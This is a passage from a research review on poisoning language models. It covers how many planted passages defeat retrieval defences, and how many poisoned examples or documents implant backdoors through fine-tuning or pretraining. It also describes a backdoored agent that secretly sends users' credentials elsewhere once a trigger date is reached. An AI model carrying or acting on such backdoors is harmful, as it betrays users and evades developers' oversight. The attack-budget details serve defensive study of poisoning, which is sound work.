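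The protection depends on how many genuine passages help. In a simplified case, each passage forms its own group and seven of the ten retrieved passages give the right answer. If b planted passages enter the list, they can push out up to b of those seven. The right answer wins as long as 7 − b is greater than b, which holds for three planted passages but not for four. If only two genuine passages help, one planted passage can force a tie. Xiang and colleagues state the general limit that the problem is solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person reading the same passages couldn't tell which to believe.

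Within that limit, the guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the whole system. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack, and Xiang and colleagues could certify that it would answer at least 38% correctly under attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly with no attack, but they could certify none of its answers. Their tests mostly allowed one bad passage among ten. Against PoisonedRAG and against passages containing malicious instructions, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%, well below the maximum the certificate allows.

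The guarantee doesn't cover questions with few genuine texts, which are the easiest to attack and made up most of the CorruptRAG study's sample. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that such schemes need many passages that each answer the question alone, and several model calls per question, which few products can support. Qian's results support both points. A simpler version of the scheme, which answered from each of five passages separately and took the most common answer, cut the ASR of one planted text from 57.5% to 38.2% at five times the running time. With ten passages, the ASR fell to 31.4% at ten times the running time. One text among ten can't form a majority, so where the attack still succeeded, the genuine passages presumably gave scattered answers or none.

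### Filters

Filters try to remove planted texts before the model reads them. The simplest look for odd language, such as text with high perplexity, and work well against strings that a program has optimised. In Qian's tests, a perplexity limit caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG's passages but only 8.7% of the fluent ones from SilentRetrieval. Fluent poison can even have lower perplexity than genuine text. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured an average of 143 for ordinary Natural Questions documents, 119 for documents with the question inserted and 74 for adversarial paraphrases written by a model. A perplexity limit strict enough to catch the last two would remove genuine documents first.

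Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore built filters into the retriever itself. RAGMask hides part of a document and checks whether its similarity to the question drops sharply, which would suggest that a few words are doing all the work. RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, embeds them separately, averages the embeddings of every combination of m fragments and keeps the documents that rank highly across most combinations. Say a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, and the system averages three at a time. There are ten combinations, and three contain both poisoned fragments. If one poisoned fragment in three is too diluted to matter, as the designers assume, the attacker controls only those three. For a planted documents in the store, their sufficient condition requires

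poisoned combinations < all combinations / (a + 1)

The condition holds against two such documents, because 3 is below 10/3, but fails against three, because 3 is above 10/4, or 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so adding a third document would not always make the attack succeed.

Neither filter helps against a passage that simply states the falsehood. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that no defense at the retrieval stage can catch such a passage, because a retriever measures what a text is about, not whether it is true. An attack using PoisonedRAG-style passages in ordinary prose will therefore probably need about as many passages with these filters as without them.

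Filtering by word overlap has the opposite weakness. Sung and colleagues rejected documents that contained nearly all of the question's words. At the strictest match, this removed every document that copied the full question. It did little harm on SciFact, but on NFCorpus it halved the clean system's ranking quality, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1, because genuine documents also repeat short questions. The same rule still let documents built from only four of the question's words into the top ten for 78% of SciFact questions. Tightening the rule enough to stop these documents severely degraded normal search on both collections. An attacker who knows less of the question is harder to filter out this way.

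### How many passages a detector catches

The number of planted passages affects how well some detectors work, though not always in the same direction. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested two detectors that examine the retrieval scores of the five fetched texts, one looking for a gap between scores and the other at their spread. They set the thresholds to flag about 1% of clean questions and ran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each benchmark. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, each detector caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the false answer. With five, neither caught any of 96. On Natural Questions with one passage, the gap detector caught 32 of 64 and the spread detector caught 36. With five, each caught one of 92. A single planted passage probably stands out because it scores far above the others, while five planted passages fill the list and have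 similar scores.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that finds the words in each retrieved text that most influence the model's answer and raises an alert when the same words recur across texts. In its balanced setting, a phrase must recur in at least four of the five retrieved texts. Against five planted passages per question, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 clean sets chosen because several genuine passages agreed on the answer. Chen and colleagues describe TRACE as a screen for coordinated poisoning, and its design means that one or two planted passages would rarely trigger it.

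An attacker who doesn't know which detector is running can't choose a number of passages that is safe against both kinds. A system running both would make it harder to use either a single passage or a full set of five, though neither team tested the combination or the counts in between.

### What the success rate hides

ASR can mislead once a defence is on. Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to every question: with and without poisoned passages, and each with and without a defence. A defence can prevent a false answer that the undefended system would have given, and it can also introduce one that the undefended system avoided. If P is the share of answers it rescues and J the share it spoils, the net benefit is

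N = P − J

Reporting only the attacks a defence prevents leaves out the false answers it introduces. TrustRAG filters suspicious texts and then reconciles the rest with what the model learned in training. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, it prevented 20 appearances of the false answer and introduced 20, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. A keyword scheme adapted from RobustRAG prevented 15 and introduced 15.

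This count was misleading because it scored any reply that contained the false answer, including replies that mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 of the changed TrustRAG replies. Of the 20 cases TrustRAG appeared to prevent, 16 were real, but only six of the 20 it appeared to introduce were. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the total was 35 without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG. The model gave "uncertain" on some replies, but its clear verdicts agreed with human readers 64 times out of 69.

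The judge's scores also show how much an attacker gains by planting more passages. The table gives the share of questions on which the defended system endorsed the false answer, counting only the 65 to 80 questions per comparison with clear verdicts.

| Defence | HotpotQA, one passage | HotpotQA, five passages | Natural Questions, one passage | Natural Questions, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
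| TrustRAG | 11% | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| Keyword scheme adapted from RobustRAG | 38% | 71% | 23% | 57% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 66% | 93% | 64% | 91% |

Going from one passage to five roughly doubled the attacker's success against the keyword scheme, as the voting argument predicts, but did not increase it against TrustRAG. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence was worse than using no defence. On HotpotQA with one passage, it raised endorsements from 35 to 61 out of 100.

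TrustRAG's low figures may come with less useful answers. On clean questions, the judge could not tell whether most of its replies were correct (147 of 200 on HotpotQA), which suggests they were vague, and Dahal and Xiong leave open whether TrustRAG preserves normal usefulness. They also tested adapted versions of each defence, so the original systems might score differently.

The study also helps explain why five planted passages work better than one when there is no defence. Dahal and Xiong reran the successful attacks, keeping one planted passage at a time. In 91 of the 92 successful five-passage attacks on Natural Questions, at least one of the five was enough alone. This was an easy test, because when all five retrieved texts were planted, the rerun left the model only one text to read. Still, the result suggests that extra passages mostly give the attack more chances to succeed and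 have little need to reinforce one another.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the defences above were tested against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Attackers who know about a defence can regain some of their lost success. Qian rewrote the attack to also optimise for the reranker's score, which raised retrieval of the planted text from 73.2% to 79.4% and the ASR from 46.8% to 51.2%, compared with 57.5% with no defence. Against the reranker combined with BM25, the ASR rose from 41.5% to 44.1%. These tests used the same small reranker for the attack and the defence, which favours the attacker, and Qian did not test the larger rerankers.

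*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) found a sharper fall and a larger recovery with a different attack, which needs two planted documents to appear in the results together. On 67,941 posts from a security forum, embedding search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attempts. Adding BM25 cut that to none. When Thornton optimised the documents for both kinds of search, the attack succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts, depending on how much weight the system gave to each. This test used only 25 attempts and a 2,000-document sample, so the percentages are rough.

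Nie and colleagues' CRCP is the most successful adaptation, since it kept its attack success rate at 89% or more through chunking and reranking. Four published defences, including TrustRAG, lowered that rate only to between 65% and 86%. In CRCP's main setting, however, the attacker needs open models of the same type as the target's to optimise the text against.

In Qian's tests, adapting the attack to a reranker raised the computing time needed to optimise one document from 15 minutes to 42, and adapting it to both the reranker and BM25 raised it to 51. The attacker still planted one document per question.

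## How many poisoned examples fine-tuning needs

Poisoned fine-tuning examples change the model during training, so no system has to retrieve them later. Published attacks have needed from about 50 examples to more than 1,000, depending partly on the behavior they trained into the model and what counted as success.

### The first counts

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that about 100 poisoned examples could be enough. The researchers fine-tuned T5, a family of language models from Google, on ten classification datasets of roughly 500 examples each, half of them about sentiment and half about toxic language. In five of these datasets they planted examples that contained a film character's name and were labelled positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks the model had not trained on and counted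 how often the model classified them as positive.

With 100 planted examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of texts containing the chosen phrase. The main experiments gave the phrase a positive slant, although the paper's abstract describes a negative one. When the attack gave the phrase a negative slant, the error rate was 81%.

The planted examples behind the 92.8% result were negative texts falsely labelled positive, a mismatch a human reviewer might notice. Correctly labelled examples were less effective: 100 of them produced errors on 55.6% of texts, 200 on 71.6% and 400 on 77.6%. An attacker who has to get past reviewers may therefore plant four times as many examples and still get a weaker result.

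Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared, using a training set of 756 tasks. They kept the number of planted examples at 756 and varied how many tasks contained them. When all the planted examples were in two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, the phrase lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

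### From percentages to counts

Many papers of that period still gave the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. This did little harm while each study used one dataset of fixed size, since 100 examples in a set of 5,000 is always 2%. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on post-training and found none that had tested how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

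Reporting the required poison as a percentage or as a count leads to very different predictions for a larger dataset. To poison a set of 100,000 examples, an attacker would have to plant about 2,000 if the attack needs 2% of the data, but only 100 if it needs a fixed 100 examples.

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Each set contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the rest was ordinary instruction data. They trained five models per setting and compared the medians.

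They also searched for a formula that fitted the results:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^p

Here n is the size of the training set and p the number of poisoned examples. As p grows, q shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches its maximum of 86%. According to the formula, an ASR of 75% requires about 26 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 29 in a set of 100,000.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula. One model they trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests, well above the formula's maximum.

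The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. They also taught it a harmless backdoor, answering in German after a trigger. With all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The threshold is rough, since most settings at the largest size had only one run.

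These counts are for poisoned examples scattered at random through the training data. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start of Llama's training data, the clean training that followed eventually removed the backdoor. When they put them all at the end, 100 examples worked but 20 did not. An attacker who contributes data usually can't choose its position, but random order is the most likely arrangement and the best one for the attack.

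Clean data sometimes matters more, as it did in the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments.

### Later thresholds

Three later studies measured how many poisoned examples different backdoors need. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired each with the single-word answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With about 50 poisoned examples, nearly every response to a triggered request began with "Sure", and the size of the set and the model made little difference.

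Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (*MetaBackdoor*, 2026) used input length as the trigger, so the text contained nothing unusual. With 90 poisoned examples, the model gave the attacker's chosen label on an average of 91% of inputs that met the length condition, with a spread of 8.5 percentage points. They reported that success levelled off at a poisoning rate of about 5%, or roughly 150 poisoned examples alongside their usual 3,000 clean ones.

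Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report the highest threshold in *SilentCall*. They trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software, to behave normally until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. After that, it added a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside address, without mentioning it in its reply. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this criterion, and installation became common from about 1,000.

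| Study | What the trigger causes | Training set | Passes | Learning rate | Poison budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Negative texts classified as positive | About 5,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 100 for 93% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000–100,000 | 1 | Not public | 50–90 for 80% |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama models | Answers that begin with "Sure" | 1,000–10,000 | 1 | 0.00005 | About 50 for nearly 100% |
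| Wen and colleagues | A chosen label | About 3,000 | 3 | 0.00005 | 90 for 91% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | A hidden command that leaks credentials | About 800–6,400 | 2 | 0.0002 | None below 750; common from about 1,000 |

### Why the thresholds differ

The reported numbers differ partly because each team defined success differently. Tan and colleagues counted "Sure" and harmful content separately. The Llama models output "Sure" almost every time but went on to give a harmful answer in only 60% to 80% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo output "Sure" just as reliably and then stopped. Fifty poisoned examples were enough to teach every model they tried to output "Sure", but even 400 produced almost no harmful answers from GPT-3.5-turbo.

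The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the success rate it must reach. In one *SilentCall* setting, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Two of them pass the 90% threshold, and three would pass the 80% threshold used for the German backdoor. Training loss, the error measure developers watch, was almost the same in all four runs, so developers could not have used it to tell which runs had learned the backdoor. In Wen and colleagues' tests, an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's label to 25% of triggered inputs, so their success rates start from a higher baseline.

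The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, also has a large effect. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90. When Wan and colleagues cut their learning rate to a tenth, the error rate from 100 poisoned examples fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, though accuracy on ordinary inputs also dropped by 8 points. Training for fewer passes through the data has a similar effect. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes instead of ten, the error rate was 21.4%.

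Neither the learning rate nor the number of passes through the data explains why *SilentCall* needed so many examples. Its learning rate was the highest that any of these teams reported, which should have reduced the number needed. Pallakonda and colleagues made two passes through the data, fewer than Wan and colleagues or Wen and colleagues, but Tan and colleagues made only one pass and needed only about 50 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. But Wen and colleagues found that their backdoor worked as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

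The behaviour is the more likely explanation. When the agent saw a date that differed from those in the benign examples only by year, it had to write an exact command next to the correct one, mid-conversation. By contrast, saying "Sure" takes one word, and answering in German uses a skill the model already has. No study has varied the behaviour while holding the model and training settings fixed, so this remains an inference.

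A backdoor seems to need more poisoned examples when the training prompts differ from those the model receives in use. The "Sure" study offers some support, because it changed the training prompts and kept the rest of the design the same. When Tan and colleagues removed the harmful requests and attached the trigger to ordinary ones, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples, instead of 50, to say "Sure" reliably to harmful requests. The 1-billion-parameter Llama then gave harmful answers only about 20% of the time.

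Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million parameters, but in their any-task attack the largest model was the most resistant. Wen and colleagues found attack success close to 100% for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 300 poisoned examples, which may have been too many to reveal a difference between sizes.

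### What benign examples do

Pallakonda and colleagues found that benign examples did little to prevent the backdoor. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed it, even when they made up almost half of the training set. The paper's other evidence is weaker than it suggests. When runs are grouped by poisoned share, the proportion that installed the backdoor rises from 0 of 18 at the lowest shares to all 4 at the highest, with one dip in between, although the paper reports no steady trend. The amount of benign data also varied only fourfold. Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold, so their tests are better evidence that adding benign data does little to prevent a backdoor.

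When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the backdoored model often sent the credentials regardless of the date. The table covers only the runs that installed the backdoor. A run counts as conditional if the model sent the credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger.

| Benign examples | Runs that stayed conditional | Median misfire rate |
|---|---|---|
| 795 | 0 of 11 | 94% |
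| 1,193 | 1 of 10 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 3 of 7 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 6 of 7 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 of 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 of 23 | 0.3% |

The structure of the data helps explain this. Each benign conversation had a poisoned counterpart that was identical except for the year and the added command, so the benign examples were the model's only evidence that the year mattered. With too few of them, a model that always sent the credentials would match most of the training data. The attacker includes benign examples because a model that leaks credentials on every request is easy to catch.

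This limits a publisher who builds the whole training set more than a contributor who slips a few examples into someone else's, since a thousand poisoned examples among 100,000 are far from a majority. But the benign data may have to resemble the poisoned data to teach the distinction, so a large set of unrelated requests might not be enough. Both the Llama tests by Souly and colleagues and the main "Sure" experiments included one refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example. A developer's own safety data would often include such refusals. If the attacker had to add them too, the number of planted items would double, from about 50 to 100 in the "Sure" study.

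A larger clean set can also hide a backdoor better. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, it gave harmful answers to about 15% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. When they used 2,500 examples without adding poisoned ones, that rate fell almost to zero.

Clean examples that contradict a backdoor weaken it. Wen and colleagues added normal examples that met the trigger's length condition but had the correct label. Raising the number of these from 20 to 100 cut attack success from 97% to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only from 98% to 95% when it was any length above a threshold.

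Further training after the poisoning can weaken a backdoor more. Souly and colleagues used 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000 to put the German backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo models, then trained the models further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the ASR below 30%. However, the developers of a real model wouldn't know which behaviour to correct, and unrelated training is less reliable. Wen and colleagues retrained a backdoored model on news classification, and its length-triggered backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

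### Getting into the set

All these counts assume that someone can place examples in a dataset that a developer has chosen and usually checked. Wan and colleagues noted that some academic collections let anyone submit tasks, and that OpenAI had trained on prompts customers typed into its website. Customers who supply only prompts can't choose the answers, so they would have to use the correctly labelled attack, which needs more poisoned examples. Tan and colleagues had in mind a contractor, annotator or dataset supplier, who could write both the prompt and the answer. A filter for harmful text would probably pass the answer "Sure", although a reviewer might notice the same one-word reply to many different requests.

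Filtering the training data can increase the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, but it also discards clean data and can reduce accuracy. Wan and colleagues trained a model briefly on the poisoned set and then removed the examples it fitted worst, since mislabelled examples tend to stand out early in training. Dropping 6.3% of the data removed half of the 100 poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate was 35.2% instead of 92.8%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. The filtering had to be done early, because by the sixth pass the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

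The attacker in *SilentCall* doesn't face this obstacle. Pallakonda and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model, and so controls every example, then publishes it for others to download. Producing 1,000 poisoned examples isn't hard for that attacker, who can generate the conversations with another language model, as the researchers did. It is much harder for a contractor to get the same 1,000 examples past a reviewer.

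## How many poisoned documents pretraining needs

An attacker who poisons pretraining data doesn't have to get past a human reviewer, but the corpus is vastly larger than a fine-tuning set. Until 2025, researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus. Later experiments found that the simplest attack needs only a few hundred documents. Harder attacks seem to need far more, and post-training almost completely removes the effects of some of them.

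### When the budget was a share

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They tested four attacks separately. In three, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth planted false comparisons and product preferences without a trigger.

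The researchers then put every model through instruction tuning and preference training on clean data. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect. The exception was the attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Its trigger often made the models' answers incoherent, but no more harmful than a clean model's.

To find the smallest effective poisoning rate, Zhang and colleagues lowered the rate for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps, down to 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001% and above, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. They didn't test the other three attacks below 0.1%.

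Every model in these experiments trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. The experiments therefore could not show whether the share or the amount of poison mattered. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in the study received about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14.

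For a trillion-token corpus, a share of 0.001% would be 10 million poisoned tokens, ten times the fixed million.

### 250 documents

To test this, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew with the model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained every combination with three random seeds, 72 models in total.

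The researchers again used the gibberish backdoor. They had each model continue 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The table covers models trained on the standard amount of text and combines their corpus sizes with approximate values from Anthropic's published charts.

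| Parameters | Corpus, in tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Point in training when gibberish began | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had by far the highest concentration of poison, yet it learned the backdoor last and most weakly. If clean text diluted the poison, the smallest model should have learned it first. With 500 poisoned documents, the difference between model sizes disappeared. All four models began producing gibberish after 20% to 25% of training and finished with rises between about 355 and 460.

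Model size and corpus size grew together in these runs. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the dilution. The extra runs test this by keeping model size fixed and training on half and double the usual amount of text. The 600-million-parameter model began to respond after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the 2-billion-parameter model after 100 to 200. For each model size, the number hardly changed across a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

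Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the widely quoted 250 is the lowest number that worked, not a measured threshold. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 and probably varies a little with model size. In runs with 250 or 500 documents, the two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125, so 150 might have been enough for them. For the smallest model, 250 may have been close to the minimum.

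The two studies agree when both results are measured in tokens. In the earlier one, Zhang and colleagues found that a million poisoned tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not. Souly and colleagues found that 420,000 worked and 168,000 did not. Zhang and colleagues had therefore found a similar number, but they reported it as a share of a corpus whose size never changed.

Zhang and colleagues note that perplexity filters may detect their attack, which uses documents full of gibberish, but other attacks leave less to find. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. They used program-optimised text that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They designed the method for data owners who want to prove that someone trained on their text, but an attacker could use it too, and a developer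 who searched the corpus for the planted response would find nothing.

### A second behaviour, and what clean training does to it

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with the switch-to-German backdoor that they also trained into GPT-3.5-turbo. Pretraining many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they resumed training from the published halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and mixed in poisoned text at rates from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

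They also resumed training from three points in Pythia's history, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches, and used batches that were entirely poisoned. Four such batches gave a high ASR at all three points. The formula they fitted to the pretraining results has no term for the amount of clean data:

ASR ≈ 0.0047^q, where q = 0.37^p

The paper's notation leaves the unit of p unclear, but the results fit if p is the number of fully poisoned batches. The formula then gives an ASR of 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four.

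Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so four batches contained about 4,000 poisoned sequences, many more than 250. That figure is probably higher than a language-switching attack would need. In the same experiments, models needed more poisoned examples when these were concentrated in a few batches, and a real attacker's documents would be spread thinly through the corpus. Nobody has measured how many scattered documents the German backdoor needs from the start of pretraining.

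Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoor slowly. The researchers used three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches to bring the ASR close to 100%, then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR fell in all three, but at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which kinds of poisoning last longest.

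In a separate run, they inserted five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and let it finish on clean text. The attack success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took more training than the last. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for strings that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon corrected this. An attacker whose documents arrive early in pretraining therefore gets a weaker backdoor that is harder to discover by accident.

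Scattered documents avoid some of this decay because the model keeps training on new ones until pretraining ends. They don't protect the backdoor from post-training, which uses only clean data.

### Whether the backdoor reaches the finished model

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Their 250-document figure applies to models that have only been pretrained, which developers rarely release as chatbots. Zhang and colleagues showed that a gibberish backdoor can survive post-training, but they wrote their poison as dialogues to help it persist. Souly and colleagues used plain text followed by gibberish, so the earlier result may not apply to their backdoors.

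In the 2025 study's one post-training experiment on a pretraining backdoor, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not they first gave the model 52,000 ordinary instruction examples. As with GPT-3.5-turbo, though, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, which a real developer would not know.

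In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a fuller test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent take an unwanted action when a trigger appeared in its input.

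The study compared two types of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, for instance through a web page. The other was ordinary text that could come up naturally in some users' requests, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after pretraining.

To measure success, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests per trigger, had the agent answer each one 32 times and counted a request as a success if the unwanted action appeared at least once. The case for this measure is that a widely used agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. It produces much higher numbers than a single attempt would. If the agent takes the unwanted action with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

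1 − (1 − s)^32

A request with a 2% chance per attempt therefore counts as a success about 48% of the time. The table gives both measures for the finished agents, with poison at 0.1% of tokens. The ranges show the lowest and highest results from three random seeds.

| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary-text trigger, single attempt | Rare-string trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, single attempt |
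|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The largest agent took the unwanted action on about half of single attempts when the trigger was ordinary text and on fewer than one in fifty when it was the rare string. Trigger type may not explain the whole gap, because the test requests also differed. The ordinary text appeared in setup requests where it was relevant, while the rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks.

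Preference training and reinforcement learning barely weakened the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Before post-training it averaged 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. A developer who tested the pretrained model for this behaviour might underestimate the backdoor. The poisoned agents matched clean ones on ordinary tasks, and without the trigger they took the unwanted action in at most 0.06% of attempts.

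This attack used far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted about 500,000 documents, averaging around 200 tokens each, to poison 0.1% of tokens. When they wrote the documents a second way, the same amount of poison reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger and 0.0% with the rare string.

Lowering the poisoning rate weakened the attack sharply. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, success fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. All three figures come from one random seed, so the 1.4% should be compared with that seed's 20.0%, not the three-seed average of 10.5%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is about six requests in 1,000, too small to be meaningful. The clean comparison runs never took the unwanted action, so the effect at 2,500 documents is probably real,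 but it is of little use to an attacker who needs reliability.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the 2025 study. The 250 documents reliably produced gibberish, while the 2,500 produced an unwanted action on about one request in 70, even with 32 attempts. The harder behaviour and the post-training probably both contributed to this difference, but no experiment separates their effects. Hu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary-text trigger below 0.1%. Its much higher starting point suggests that it might have remained more effective at lower doses, so the most important budget in their study is unknown.

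### When post-training removes a backdoor

Preference training can disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the instruction-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse planted a backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Clean preference training disabled a backdoor planted at a lower poisoning rate in models of three sizes. Afterward, a reward model, which grades answers, gave similar scores to responses with and without the trigger.

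Both teams used preference data from the same public collection of human judgements about harmless answers. That data is used to train models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor in refusal, but it contains little about how an agent should operate a computer. The same explanation fits two earlier results. Safety training removed the harmful-request backdoor in the study by Zhang and colleagues but not the gibberish one, and English answers to German questions removed the language-switching backdoor from Pythia.

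The pattern is inferred from experiments that differ in many other ways, including the stage at which the poison entered. It has at least one apparent exception. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors in Anthropic models survived safety training aimed at bad behaviour, especially in larger models. But Hubinger's team installed the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, not by adding a few documents to a pretraining corpus.

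If the pattern holds, an attacker does best to choose a behaviour that clean post-training does not address. The choice of behaviour then matters more than the number of poisoned documents, because extra documents are wasted if later training corrects the behaviour.

### Shifting a preference between two companies

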